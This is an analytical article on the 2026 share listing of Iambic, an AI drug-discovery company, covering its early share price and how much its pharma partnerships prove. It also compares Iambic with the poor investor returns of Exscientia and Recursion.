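When the share sale took place, Iambic had already applied to test its next drug, IAM217, in people. It filed the application on 5 October, according to Nexithon Technologies. US regulators normally have 30 days to object, so a trial could have begun from early November. $15 million would pay for only a small part of a cancer drug's development. If each patient costs $150,000, a plausible figure for an early cancer trial, 100 patients would use up the full amount.

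### The first two days of trading

Iambic's shares were at about $24.50 by midday on 16 October, their second day of trading, according to Bell (2026) in *Iambic CEO on taking an AI drug company public*. That was 53 percent above the sale price and valued the whole company at about $1.16 billion. At that price, the shares that existed before the sale were worth about $930 million, well above the April valuation.

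Iambic receives no more cash when the price of shares it has already sold rises. Selling the same 9,375,000 shares at $24.50 would have raised about $80 million more, which is more than the company plans to spend on IAM1363. Banks often price new shares a little low so that the first buyers profit, but a gap this large is expensive for a company that needs money for trials.

The rise is better evidence of demand than the choice of banks, but only a small part of the company was available to trade. If ARK and Duquesne bought and kept $60 million of shares, other investors had about 5.6 million shares, or 12 percent of the total. With so few shares for sale, a moderate number of eager buyers can raise the price a lot. Existing shareholders usually agree not to sell for 180 days, which would end around mid-April 2027. The price after that will better reflect what investors think of Iambic.

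The sale was small for the year. Babu (2026), in *Milestone Monday*, counted 26 US stock market listings by drug companies by 19 October, which raised $8.19 billion in total. They raised $315 million on average, more than twice as much as Iambic, though a few very large sales could have pulled the average up. Babu also found that offerings were shrinking and that many of the new shares had fallen below their sale price. Iambic's strong start was therefore not simply part of a general rise.

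### How reports of the sale used the AbbVie deal

In reports of the share sale, pharmaphorum named AbbVie first among the partners Iambic's platform had attracted. Nexithon Technologies wrote that "large pharma has bought the pitch" and that the partnerships bring "near-term revenue and external validation".

An upfront payment does add to Iambic's revenue, but the companies had not announced the amount, and accounting rules will probably spread it over several years. Takeda's possible $1.7 billion is an even weaker guide to near-term revenue. It is more than twice Iambic's value at the share sale price, so investors clearly did not expect the company to receive most of it.

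The point about validation is stronger, especially if AbbVie tested Enchant before paying. But a large drugmaker can afford to try several AI suppliers and expect most of them to disappoint, so AbbVie's decision to sign is good evidence that Iambic's technology looked worth trying and weaker evidence that it works.

Takeda, Bayer and AbbVie all signed with Iambic within eight months. Each must have done some checks of its own, but Bayer and AbbVie knew that Takeda had already signed, which may have made their decisions easier. If so, the three deals give investors weaker evidence about Iambic than three independent decisions would.

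Iambic had no public share price on 21 September, so there was no same-day price change to give a rough idea of what investors thought the AbbVie deal was worth. By the time trading began, investors were also weighing Enchant version 3, the cancer drugs and the terms of the share sale, so nobody can separate the deal's effect on the share price.

Nexithon Technologies suggests waiting to see whether the partnerships produce milestone payments, which it calls "the only outside proof" that AI-designed molecules are worth paying for at scale. That is a sensible test, but it would also be good evidence if AbbVie or Takeda extended its agreement after two years of seeing how the predictions turned out. An extension could even be better evidence than an early milestone payment, because the partner would be spending new money with much more knowledge than it had when it first signed.

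### What happened to Exscientia and Recursion

Investors in earlier AI drug companies have mostly done badly. According to Bell, shares in Exscientia, a British company that used AI to design small molecules, had fallen about 80 percent from their debut price when it agreed in 2024 to sell itself to Recursion. Recursion's own shares fell about 78 percent, from $18 when they were first sold to just under $4 by October 2026. Exscientia's shareholders were paid in Recursion shares, so those who kept them lost even more. A 78 percent fall would take Iambic's shares from $16 to about $3.50.

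Recursion's total value has fallen by a little less than its share price, because the company has issued many new shares since its listing, including those it used to buy Exscientia. Both companies also listed in 2021, near the end of a boom in biotechnology shares, and shares in many drug companies unrelated to AI fell heavily afterwards.

Bell reports that Iambic believes it will do better. Miller has cited the partnerships as support, saying in February that the Takeda deal "further validates our industry-leading technology". In the same announcement, Iambic claimed to have brought new drug candidates to human trials "with unprecedented speed and across multiple target classes". IAM1363 did reach trials quickly, but it was the only one of Iambic's own drugs in patients at the time.

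Exscientia is the more worrying comparison for Iambic because it also designed new small molecules, built an automated laboratory and promised much faster discovery. It said that it and its Japanese partner Sumitomo had needed less than 12 months to find DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder that entered trials in 2020. That is faster than Iambic's two years for IAM1363, though Exscientia's figure does not cover all the same work. Sumitomo dropped DSP-1181 after phase 1.

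Exscientia also had large partners. In 2022 Sanofi agreed to pay it $100 million upfront and up to $5.2 billion in milestones for drugs in cancer and immunology, two of the fields AbbVie has chosen. The deal's headline value was three times that of Iambic's deal with Takeda, but Exscientia's shares kept falling. Recursion worked with Bayer, as Iambic does, and Nvidia invested in both Recursion and Iambic. So neither large partners nor Nvidia's support is a good reason to expect a different result for Iambic.

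Iambic does have some advantages. Tumours shrank in some of the patients who took its first drug, which is more than Exscientia could show when it listed its shares in 2021. AI models have also improved greatly since then, and Enchant version 3 had no equivalent at the time.

Iambic also listed at a lower valuation, $758 million, than Recursion and Exscientia, which were each worth well over $2 billion when they listed. A lower starting valuation reduces the risk of disappointment, and one successful drug could make a large difference to the company's value. The rise in the share price to $24.50 reduced that advantage for anyone who bought after the sale.
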